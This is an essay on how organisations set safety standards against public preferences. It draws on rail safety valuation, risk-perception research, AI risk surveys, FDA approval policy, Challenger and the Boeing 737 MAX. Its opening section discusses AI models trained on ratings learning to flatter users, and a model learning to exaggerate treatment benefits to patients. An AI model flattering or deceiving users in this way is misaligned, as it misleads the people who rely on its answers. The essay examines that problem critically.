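Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a similar case about AI models in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to reward flattery over correction even though people say they want accuracy. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train models to meet minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no user's or culture's preferences could lower. They describe these standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter.

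The model should maximise competence within the limits set by the other three goals. It should give the accurate, honest and lawful answer that best solves the user's problem, and refuse if no answer meets all three conditions.

This arrangement matters most when a lie would help. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so a model judged only on patients' health would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan call this the "paternalism loophole" and close it by refusing to weigh honesty against good results. A model may choose what to emphasise, as a tactful doctor does, but it may not make things up.

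Models should adapt to local customs and to disagreements that no outside test can settle, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation, but they should not adapt to views that fall below the floor, however common those views are. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard this tolerance of bribery as a reasonable response to bad institutions, but they think a model that helped people pay bribes would keep those institutions going.

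The democratic objection is that rules people have negotiated have a legitimacy that rules derived from principles lack. Kazeev and Phan reply that a norm's legitimacy is separate from its quality, since majorities have endorsed discrimination. They add that training on ratings is hardly democratic, because it reflects the views of whichever raters the budget covered.

Both points are fair, but neither gives a developer the authority to set the floor. If legitimacy and quality are separate, a good norm can be illegitimate too. Someone could agree with all four goals and still object to a company imposing them.

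The floor also supports fewer conclusions than Kazeev and Phan draw from it. They admit that it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each of its four goals can be tested against something other than people's preferences, as accuracy can be tested against the facts. Yet they also want models to reject widespread hostility to gay people, and they count 67 countries where consensual gay sex is a crime. Lawfulness, which they define as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, gives no grounds for rejecting those laws, because a state can apply them predictably. The objection to them rests on equal treatment, which is not among the four goals. Many readers will share that value, but Kazeev and Phan don't put it to the test they apply to the goals.

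Kazeev and Phan also set a standard of honesty that doesn't depend on what people would want, even on reflection. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would collectively want if it were wiser, better informed and more united. Kazeev and Phan would require a model to be honest even if that wiser humanity approved of kindly lies.

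### Speaking for people who disagree

Anyone who claims to know what people would want on reflection can substitute his own values for theirs. He can treat agreement as proof that he is right and disagreement as a sign that people have not reflected enough. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can use that claim to bully them.

This worry is partly about paternalism, which means overruling someone for her own good. Cancelling a crossing to protect the passengers is paternalistic, but cancelling it to protect the lifeboat crew is not, and neither is the German rule on age. The risk of misrepresenting people extends beyond paternalism, because a company that misjudges how much danger the lifeboat crew would accept wrongs them even if it never tells them what is good for them.

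Goodin thought his proposal was a gentler kind of paternalism because it appeals to preferences the person already has, and because it only leaves a wish out of a count without forcing anyone to do anything. The second reason gives little support to a ferry company that closes its gate, because the company both ignores a passenger's wish and stops her from acting on it.

People do change their minds when they learn more, and are sometimes grateful that someone stopped them, so none of this shows that considered preferences don't exist. But an organisation that relies on such preferences needs evidence of them from a source other than itself.

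### Panels, later approval and published reasons

The most direct evidence comes from letting people reflect and then asking what they want. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to do this. Organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Electricity companies in Texas did this with their customers in the late 1990s, and the share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from about half to more than four-fifths.

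A panel can also find against the organisation, which never happens in an imagined conversation. But whoever writes the briefing papers can bias the result, and few organisations could afford a panel for every rule. The Texas companies also asked only customers. A panel on imposed risks would have to include bystanders, and it could never include Kitcher's future generations. A panel also doesn't change the minds of people who did not take part, so the wider public may still reject its conclusions.

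Goodin suggested a different check, in which officials act on what they expect the public to eventually approve, and voters could punish them if the approval never came. This works best for frequent decisions with visible results and badly for rare accidents. If each cancelled crossing would have carried a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, there would be an average of 19,999 needless cancellations for every useful one, and passengers might never approve of a sensible rule. Approval can also come too easily, because people get used to a restriction, or because those who hated it have left and nobody asks them. If a standard is too loose, some of the people who would object may have died as a result.

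Publishing reasons takes less work, and an organisation can do it for every rule before anyone is hurt. The German commission asked that guidance on programming cars be made public and reviewed by an independent body. Awad and colleagues thought that policymakers who gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a backlash when a car killed a child. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its rationale, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it.

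People can give reasons that hide their motives, however. Goodin admitted that if a parliament banned racist arguments from its debates, members could still pass racist laws by giving other grounds for them. A company can publish a high-minded reason for a rule it adopted to avoid bad headlines. Published reasons are useful mainly when they include a claim that somebody else can test. The ferry company could state that most passengers and lifeboat volunteers would accept its limit of three and a half metres after seeing the wave data, and let an independent body show the data to a sample of them and ask. If they still wanted a different limit, the company would have to change the rule or stop claiming that it served what they would want on reflection.

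## Are public judgements of risk mistakes or different values?

Jonathan Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* cites a survey that asked about 1,000 people to guess how many passengers die in British railway accidents each year. The average guess, excluding extreme answers, was 99, but the true figure over the previous decade was about six. Suppose these people also want the government to spend far more on preventing a death on the railways than on the roads. If they want this because they believe trains kill 99 passengers a year, a minister who refuses is doing what they would ask for if they knew the facts. If they know the number is six and still want the spending, because they think a death in a train crash is worse or more unjust, the minister is overruling them.

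An organisation that departs from public opinion will usually prefer to say that the public is mistaken, because correcting people's facts is less presumptuous than overruling their values, as with the cancelled ferry. Psychologists have studied for half a century whether public judgements of risk reflect mistakes or different values, and they have found good evidence for both.

### Tornadoes and asthma

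In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate yearly US deaths from each of 41 causes. As a guide, they told one group that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year. The table gives rounded figures for five of the causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 180 |
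| Tornadoes | 90 | 560 |
| Asthma | 1,900 | 510 |
| Diabetes | 39,000 | 1,500 |
| Stroke | 209,000 | 7,100 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Some of this happens whenever people are unsure, because uncertain guesses bunch towards the middle. But bunching alone would not change the order of the causes, yet people ranked tornadoes above asthma, which killed about twenty times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought people judged a cause by how easily they could remember or imagine it, and news coverage makes tornadoes easier to remember.

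In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another fault. He argued that when an outcome is frightening, people think about how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He cited an experiment in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance of one. When the threat was losing $20, they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

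British officials met a similar problem when they tried to find out how much the public valued road safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a 1982 survey that asked 1,103 people how much extra they would pay for a coach that cut their risk of death by 4 in 100,000, and how much for a cut of 7 in 100,000. A second question asked about two sizes of risk reduction from a car safety feature. Excluding people who would pay nothing, over a third gave the same price for both sizes in both questions. It is hard to think of a value that would justify paying no more for the larger reduction.

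### Dread, control and fairness

Other research suggests that people care about more than the number of deaths. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from imposed ones, such as electricity generation, that bring the same benefit. That fits the complaint of the lifeboat volunteer, who has no say in whether the ferry sails. But Starr inferred which risks people accept from the death rates they lived with, and someone who lives beside a polluting power station may not know the risk or may be unable to afford to move.

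Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated hazards on many qualities. These qualities fell into two main clusters. The first, which he named "dread risk", combined lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second covered whether a hazard was new, invisible or slow to do harm. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated, while experts' ratings of risk mostly followed expected deaths.

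In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet laypeople in this research gave low estimates of deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year, so they had not simply exaggerated the usual death toll. They did expect a bad year to be disastrous, which is a factual prediction. The ranking therefore combines a belief about how bad an accident would be with a judgement about how much weight accidents deserve. Fairness is more clearly a matter of values, because counting deaths cannot show that people are wrong to mind who bears a risk and who profits from it.

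Knowing more doesn't always make people agree about risk. Dan Kahan, a law professor, and colleagues surveyed 1,540 Americans about climate change in a 2012 study. People who did better on questions about science and numbers were slightly less worried on average, but they were also more divided. Higher scores went with more concern among people with an egalitarian outlook and less among those who favoured hierarchy and individual enterprise. Kahan suggests that people use what they know to defend their own group's position. If he is right, people's values can distort their beliefs about facts, and a disagreement that persists despite any amount of education can still be about the facts rather than about how much risk to accept.

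### British Rail's guess about its passengers

After a crash at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, the judge who led the inquiry recommended automatic train protection, which brakes a train if its driver goes too fast or passes a red signal. According to the trade magazine StrategicRISK, he expected it to cost £140 million. British Rail, the state operator, tested it on two lines and estimated that installing it everywhere would cost £750 million.

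Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, calculates that the system would have cost £482 million over twenty years, discounted to 1994 values. It would have prevented £25 million worth of deaths and injuries and £32 million worth of damage and disruption, a benefit of 12 pence for each pound spent. Evans valued each death prevented at £784,000, so the £25 million represents about 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. After subtracting the savings on damage and disruption, the cost is about £14 million per death prevented. The Independent printed the same figure and complained that councils could not find the money for traffic calming. In 2004, a transport minister told Parliament that saving a life cost about £10 million on the railways and £100,000 on the roads (Hansard, 2004).

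The public might consider a rail death worse than a road death, because passengers can't control a train and a crash can kill dozens of them at once. This gave officials a possible reason to pay more for rail safety, and in 1994 British Rail built it into its rules. For accidents in which people had substantial control, such as a fall from a platform, it valued preventing a death at £715,330, the same as on the roads. For accidents that endangered many people with little control, it used £2 million, 2.8 times as much. Jones-Lee and Spackman explain that the multiplier allowed for six factors, including dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. But it was based on the judgement of experienced decision-makers, who were guessing at what passengers would want.

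Even this premium could not justify automatic train protection. Multiplying the £25 million by 2.8 and adding the savings on damage gives £102 million, about a fifth of the cost. In March 1995 the government decided not to install it. The transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents the system would prevent accounted for about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995).

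### Trading rail deaths against road deaths

*Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2002) reports a study from late 1998 in which researchers asked the public instead. The 130 participants, from four areas of England and Wales, met in groups of four or five but answered alone. The researchers offered each person a choice between preventing deaths on the railways and preventing deaths on the roads, then found the numbers at which that person considered the two equally good. Someone who thinks preventing 10 rail deaths is as good as preventing 20 road deaths values preventing each rail death twice as highly.

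The method used to combine people's answers can change the result considerably. Suppose half the people value a rail death at twice a road death, and the other half value it at half. The average value of a rail death relative to a road death is 1.25, which suggests that the public gives rail deaths more weight. But the average value of a road death relative to a rail death is also 1.25, which suggests the opposite. The researchers eventually gave each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option the appropriate fraction. In this example, rail and road both average 0.75, so the ratio is 1. In an earlier study of the London Underground, the simple average put the value of preventing a death there at 1.51 times the road value, whereas the scoring method put it at 1.16.

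The 1998 participants valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death, as measured by the scoring method. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to favour rail.

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. Automatic train protection would have prevented the crash. A few months later the researchers repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area, and set a quota of at least 40% for regular rail users. If the public placed a large premium on rail safety, this study should have shown it. The ratio was 1.003, compared with the 2.8 that British Rail's experts had settled on. It rose only to 1.157 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train.

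These were small studies, and Jones-Lee helped to run several of them. But a 2006 survey of nearly 3,000 people also found only a small premium for large accidents. Respondents valued preventing a death in a major collision 1.18 times as much as preventing a single passenger's death.

The experts were right that people dread train crashes. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, separated dread from frequency by asking 78 people to choose which of two risks to increase. They first showed participants only the existing level of each risk, then offered similar choices with the causes named. Participants feared train accidents, murder and drowning more than frequency alone could explain. But they also cared about how large a risk already was, and the risk of dying in a train crash is so small that this roughly cancelled out the effect of dread.

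The public did want to distinguish between victims by how responsibly they had behaved. In the 2006 survey, people valued saving an adult trespasser taking a short cut at 41% of the value of saving a responsible passenger, and a drunk passenger who fell from a platform at 33%. The researchers recommended that the railways apply a figure of about 40% to people who behaved irresponsibly or illegally. The industry kept one value for everybody because it doubted that the discount would stand up in court. It thus refused to make a distinction that mattered a lot to the public, although it had once paid extra for one that mattered little. The refusal may have been right because, like the German rule against choosing victims by age, it treats people equally where the majority would not.

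### Why the railways stayed strict

After this research, the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated the railways, stopped encouraging a higher value for preventing deaths on rail than on road, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The rail industry used the road figure from 2003. But in 2002 and 2003 it installed a simpler braking system that cost £550 million and brought £99 million in safety benefits.

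Evans gives reasons for such decisions that have little to do with how the public values preventing a rail death. After a crash, people blame whoever turned down the device that would have prevented it. British law also expects a company to pay for a precaution unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. That test dates from a 1949 case in which a coal miner's widow had received £984. In real terms, the official value of preventing a death is now about sixty times that sum. Passengers did widely support the braking system, though taxpayers probably bore most of the cost.

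Wolff offers a better defence of the spending. If one aim of safety policy is to make people feel safe, an expensive device that prevents few deaths may still do some good, especially since public information campaigns rarely calm anyone. But money spent calming a fear based on a wrong estimate of the risk could have prevented more deaths on the roads.

### Experts and the public on AI

Surveys about AI risk show a gap between experts and the public much like the one Slovic found for nuclear power. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 dangers, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the dangers as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The two groups agreed more about how the dangers ranked, since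 both thought the collapse of civilisation less likely than economic harm but much worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell which group is wrong. Voters may react to vivid subjects such as terrorism, and experts have reasons to play down harms that their own work may cause. Also, only 120 of the 8,000 experts invited replied.

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) used larger samples, of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally. Both groups could be right about their own prospects, because people who build AI for a living are well placed to gain from it.

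Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, come closest to separating beliefs from values. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts to each rate 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
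|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group's ratings of risk (*R*) and benefit (*B*) predicted its overall verdict:

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195*R* + 0.623*B*

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361*R* + 0.703*B*

The gap between the public's overall verdict and the experts' comes mostly from different judgements of how risky and how useful AI will be. Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the public gave risk nearly twice the weight that experts did, but this difference explains little of the gap. If the experts had kept their own weights and accepted the public's average ratings of risk and benefit, their verdict would have been about −20, almost the same as the public's.

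The ratings of risk and benefit may already reflect people's values, even though the disagreement looks like one about facts. For example, whether someone considers an AI that decides legal cases "useful" depends partly on what they think courts are for.

### How reliable the experts are

A public that is more worried than the experts is mistaken only if the experts are right. Experts have a poor record of predicting the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, AI specialists put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6% on average. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

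Underestimating AI progress is different from underestimating harm, because faster progress could also bring cures sooner. But experts who are wrong about what AI will soon be able to do have a weaker claim to correct the public about how it might harm them. Much of the subject also lies outside their field, since training in machine learning does not qualify someone to predict unemployment or how a government will use surveillance.

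Experts also disagree among themselves. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A developer that wants to tell the public the true level of danger would first have to decide which expert's estimate to use.

### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

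A developer setting a safety threshold needs to know how large a risk the public would tolerate, but most surveys about AI measure concern instead. In the 2024 Survey Assessing Risks from AI, about eight in ten of the 1,141 Australians surveyed agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority. That shows the subject matters to Australians, but someone who agreed could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe or refuse a one-in-a-billion chance.

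If asked what level of risk is acceptable, many people would probably say "zero", as railway managers do when they declare that all preventable accidents should be prevented, because the question doesn't mention what zero would cost. People who neglect probability would also give much the same answer about a risk of one in ten thousand as about one in a million. The London Underground researchers decided against asking what people would pay for safety because they would have had to express the changes in risk in millionths.

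The rail researchers' method of trading deaths against deaths might work better. Suppose that holding back a new model would cause 1,000 deaths by delaying medical research, and that releasing it carries some chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. Someone who counts every death equally would accept a chance of up to about 1 in 10,000. A researcher could vary the chance until each participant found the two options equally bad. A participant who reached that point at 1 in 100,000 would be treating a death in the disaster as ten times as bad, if she believed the figures. The rail studies found that people gave hardly any extra weight to deaths in large accidents, but that result may not apply here, because a country might not recover from losing ten million people as it does from a train crash.

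### Giving people the facts

A practical way to tell a mistake from a value is to give people the facts and see whether their judgement changes. An official could tell the people who guessed 99 deaths that the real number is six, then ask again how much they want to spend on trains.

The test can mislead because people may change their answer to please whoever is running the survey, or keep it because they don't believe what they hear. Wolff lists scientists, civil servants and the government among those the public says it distrusts, and Kahan's results suggest that well-informed people can be good at explaining away inconvenient facts. With AI, more information may not move people in the direction a developer expects. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which familiarity went with greater trust.

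Asking people to suppose a number avoids some of this. In the 2007 study, participants compared two unnamed risks, so they did not have to accept anyone's claim about train crashes. If people accept an unnamed 1 in 10,000 risk but refuse it once they learn it comes from an AI model, a researcher can ask why the source matters to them. Their answer may be a prediction, such as that these systems always fail in the end, or a point about fairness, such as that the company takes the profit while strangers take the risk. Better test results won't answer the point about fairness.

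Hypothetical numbers are especially useful for AI because nobody knows the real ones. A developer could ask its engineers and a sample of the public whether they would accept a model's release at various stated chances of disaster, given the same stated benefits. If both groups accept about the same maximum chance, their disagreement is about how dangerous the model is, and further testing may narrow it. If the public's limit is 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' is 1 in 1,000, a developer that uses the engineers' limit is setting a looser standard than the people who would bear the risk would accept, and it can't justify this by saying that the public misunderstands the technology.

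## How well have organisations protected the public by their own standards?

An organisation whose limit differs from the public's may also argue that people end up safer when experts set the limit and ignore outside wishes. Inflation has tended to be lower where politicians had less control over central banks, which gives this argument some support. For physical safety, much of the evidence comes from case histories, which include errors of too much caution and too little. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was stricter than dying patients wanted. NASA and Boeing took risks that astronauts and passengers had no reason to suspect.

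### AIDS patients and the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA lets a company sell a new drug only after trials show that it is safe and that it works. Congress added the second requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Her caution is probably the best example of an expert standard protecting people who did not know they were in danger.

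By the late 1980s drug approval usually took three to seven years, and many people with AIDS would not live that long. AZT was the only licensed drug against the virus, and some patients could not tolerate it or did not respond to it. A patient with no other treatment had much more to lose from a delay in getting a useful drug than from trying one that failed.

On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters led by the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Police arrested nearly 175 of them, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). ACT UP wanted faster approval, access to drugs after the first phase of trials, an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo, and places in trials for people of all backgrounds. The protesters were asking for a part in setting the FDA's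 standards as well as for looser ones, and chanted "We're the experts, let us in!", as The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported at the time.

Days later the FDA announced that it could cut the approval time for drugs against life-threatening illnesses by a third to a half. If a drug did well in early tests, the agency might let the company skip the final phase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. One of two larger changes that followed was the "parallel track", which let patients take an experimental drug during its trial if they had no satisfactory treatment and could not join the trial. About 12,000 people received stavudine this way, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*.

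The other change, accelerated approval, became a formal rule in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that probably predicts a benefit to patients, but the company must confirm the benefit later. The FDA had already done something similar in 1991 with the drug ddI. According to the Treatment Action Group, an organisation of AIDS activists, ddI slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, which HIV destroys. The FDA approved it before the final results showed whether that rise made patients healthier.

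People still argue about how much of this the protesters caused. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of US policy on HIV, credits activists with speeding up approval by two years or more. According to the magazine POZ, David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, later suggested that the agency would have approved the drugs in due time anyway. The activist Peter Staley objected that Kessler had left out the activists' role. Anthony Fauci, who directed government research on infectious diseases, described the old approach as rigid and unsuited to HIV in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, and said that "the activists knew it".

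### What faster approval cost

Patients got drugs sooner but knew less about them. The Treatment Action Group (August 1995) pointed out that small studies of surrogate endpoints were producing the favourable results about AIDS drugs, while large trials that counted illness and death were producing the unfavourable ones. Companies therefore had a financial reason to avoid the large trials.

The activists themselves disagreed about this. When Hoffmann-La Roche had a promising new drug, saquinavir, the Treatment Action Group discouraged the FDA from inviting an application for accelerated approval. The group proposed a large, simple trial to find out whether adding such a drug delayed AIDS or death. According to POZ, many people feared the group was taking away a treatment they needed.

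Gregg Gonsalves, who belonged to both organisations, looks back on the campaign in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. He still thinks the FDA of the 1980s was too slow. But he writes that activists soon saw that access to drugs would not save them unless they knew which drugs worked, and they adopted the slogan "Access AND answers". He regrets that drug companies and their political allies used the protests to weaken the standard of proof for other diseases. The National Academies' *Accelerated Approval* presentation reports about 300 approvals under the rule and significant benefit to patients, but also late confirmatory trials and slow withdrawals of drugs that failed them.

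The slogan that the FDA was killing people was therefore only partly right. Close to 400,000 Americans had died of AIDS by about 1996, when effective drug combinations arrived, but most of the earlier drugs did not work well enough to have saved them. Gonsalves's change of mind also illustrates the difference between expressed and considered preferences. After studying trial design for years, the activists wanted a standard stricter than their first demands but looser than the FDA's original one, and no official in 1988 could have claimed to know they would.

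### A different threshold for each disease

In drug trials, the usual rule allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether that figure makes sense for every disease. Their method is similar to the engineer's method for deciding whether to release an AI model that might be dangerous. Let *c*₁ be the harm to each patient if the FDA approves a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm to each patient if it rejects a useful one. Approval then does less harm on average than rejection if *q*, the probability after the trial that the drug works, is above *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

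Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain where the numbers come from in an earlier version of the analysis, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They measured *c*₂ by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using national figures for deaths and disability in 2010. They used the same data to set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. They assumed that half of the drugs entering a trial work, and counted the harm that longer trials do by exposing volunteers to useless drugs and delaying useful ones. They then calculated the trial size and threshold that would do the least harm overall. The second column of figures below follows from their severity scores and the formula, and the last column gives their results.

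| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Lowest *q* that justifies approval | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 13% | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 41% | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

In the 2019 version, the best threshold is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too loose for prostate cancer. The figure for HIV is close to the usual 2.5% because effective drugs had made the disease much less deadly by 2010. With the death rates of 1988, the same method would have produced a much looser threshold, which is what the protesters recommended.

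Companies' responses to the method can undermine it. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion. Under a 2.5% threshold, a company that tests a drug it knows to be useless can expect to earn $25 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it has no reason to run the trial. Under a 27.8% threshold, it can expect $278 million. Companies would then submit many more bad drugs, and the assumption that half of them work would no longer hold. A regulator that loosened its standard to help dying patients might end up approving mostly useless drugs for them. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore recommends a threshold of about a quarter of the ratio of the trial's cost to the drug's revenue, which is 1.25% in this example.

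According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance now accepts trial designs that are not tied to the usual error rate, but only in particular contexts and if the company and the agency agree.

### Asking patients about an obesity implant

In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in the nerve between the stomach and the brain. *Two-Year Outcomes of Vagal Nerve Blocking (vBloc) for the Treatment of Obesity* describes how surgeons place two leads around the nerve and a rechargeable device under the skin. In the main trial, patients with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than patients with an inactive one. The trial therefore failed to meet its own target, a difference of at least 10 points.

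The FDA approved the device anyway, partly because of a survey it had sponsored. In the survey, people with obesity chose between hypothetical devices that differed in weight loss, side effects and other features. Their choices showed that some of them would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss it offered.

This is a good case for following patients' preferences, because those who choose the implant bear nearly all the physical risk, and anyone who finds it too risky can refuse the operation. The survey also left factual questions, such as how much weight patients lost, to experts. But a company seeking approval could look for respondents who are unusually willing to accept risk. The FDA published guidance on evidence about patients' preferences in 2016, and *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* criticises the guidance for not explaining how to gather the data or what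 the agency will accept.

### The seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA's original standard allowed no gas damage to the rings. Engineers found problems with the joints from the late 1970s, and they found eroded rings after some flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened next the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time the engineers found damage, they worked out a cause and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to regard some erosion as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When later damage was worse than they had expected, they reinterpreted that as acceptable too. Each exception became the baseline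 for judging the next, until the people closest to the work accepted damage that an outsider would have found alarming.

Thirty-four people in three locations held a conference call on 27 January 1986 about the next morning's launch of Challenger (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The overnight forecast was 22°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold would stiffen the boosters' O-rings, and recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. During the call, this limit gave way to a vaguer warning that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness" (Geraghty, *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*). NASA's managers wanted better evidence than the engineers had, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

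NASA's records contained evidence that cold made damage to the shuttle's O-rings more likely. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had suffered heat damage to the rings, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damage, but the pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. Anyone with the full list of flights could have found the pattern quickly, but few people outside the programme had the list.

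The safe returns were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th, and a vehicle that fails on average once in every 25 flights has a 38% chance of completing its first 24 without an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The public, which had followed the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe's preparations for the flight, had heard much more from the managers than from the engineers.

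Vaughan found that nobody had broken NASA's rules, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She rejected a common explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, replacing the managers would have done little, because conscientious successors would have inherited the same idea of what damage was normal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

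The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. These "authorized representatives" act for the FAA while the company pays their wages. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in certain conditions, using a reading from only one of the plane's two angle sensors. Boeing's own design guidelines required that MCAS not interfere with the pilot's flying, and federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called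 the result "catastrophic".

Boeing kept the design and looked for ways to reduce scrutiny of it. In 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In 2015 another representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the software. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved this did not know about the redesign.

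Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Other failures contributed to the first crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the crew who had regained control of the same plane a day earlier did not record how. But the pilots could hardly have prepared for MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

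The committee found that four authorized representatives at Boeing knew about the ten-second test, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, testified that he had told his general manager the military would stop production over problems like those he was seeing. According to Pierson, the manager answered that the military "is not a profit-making organization".

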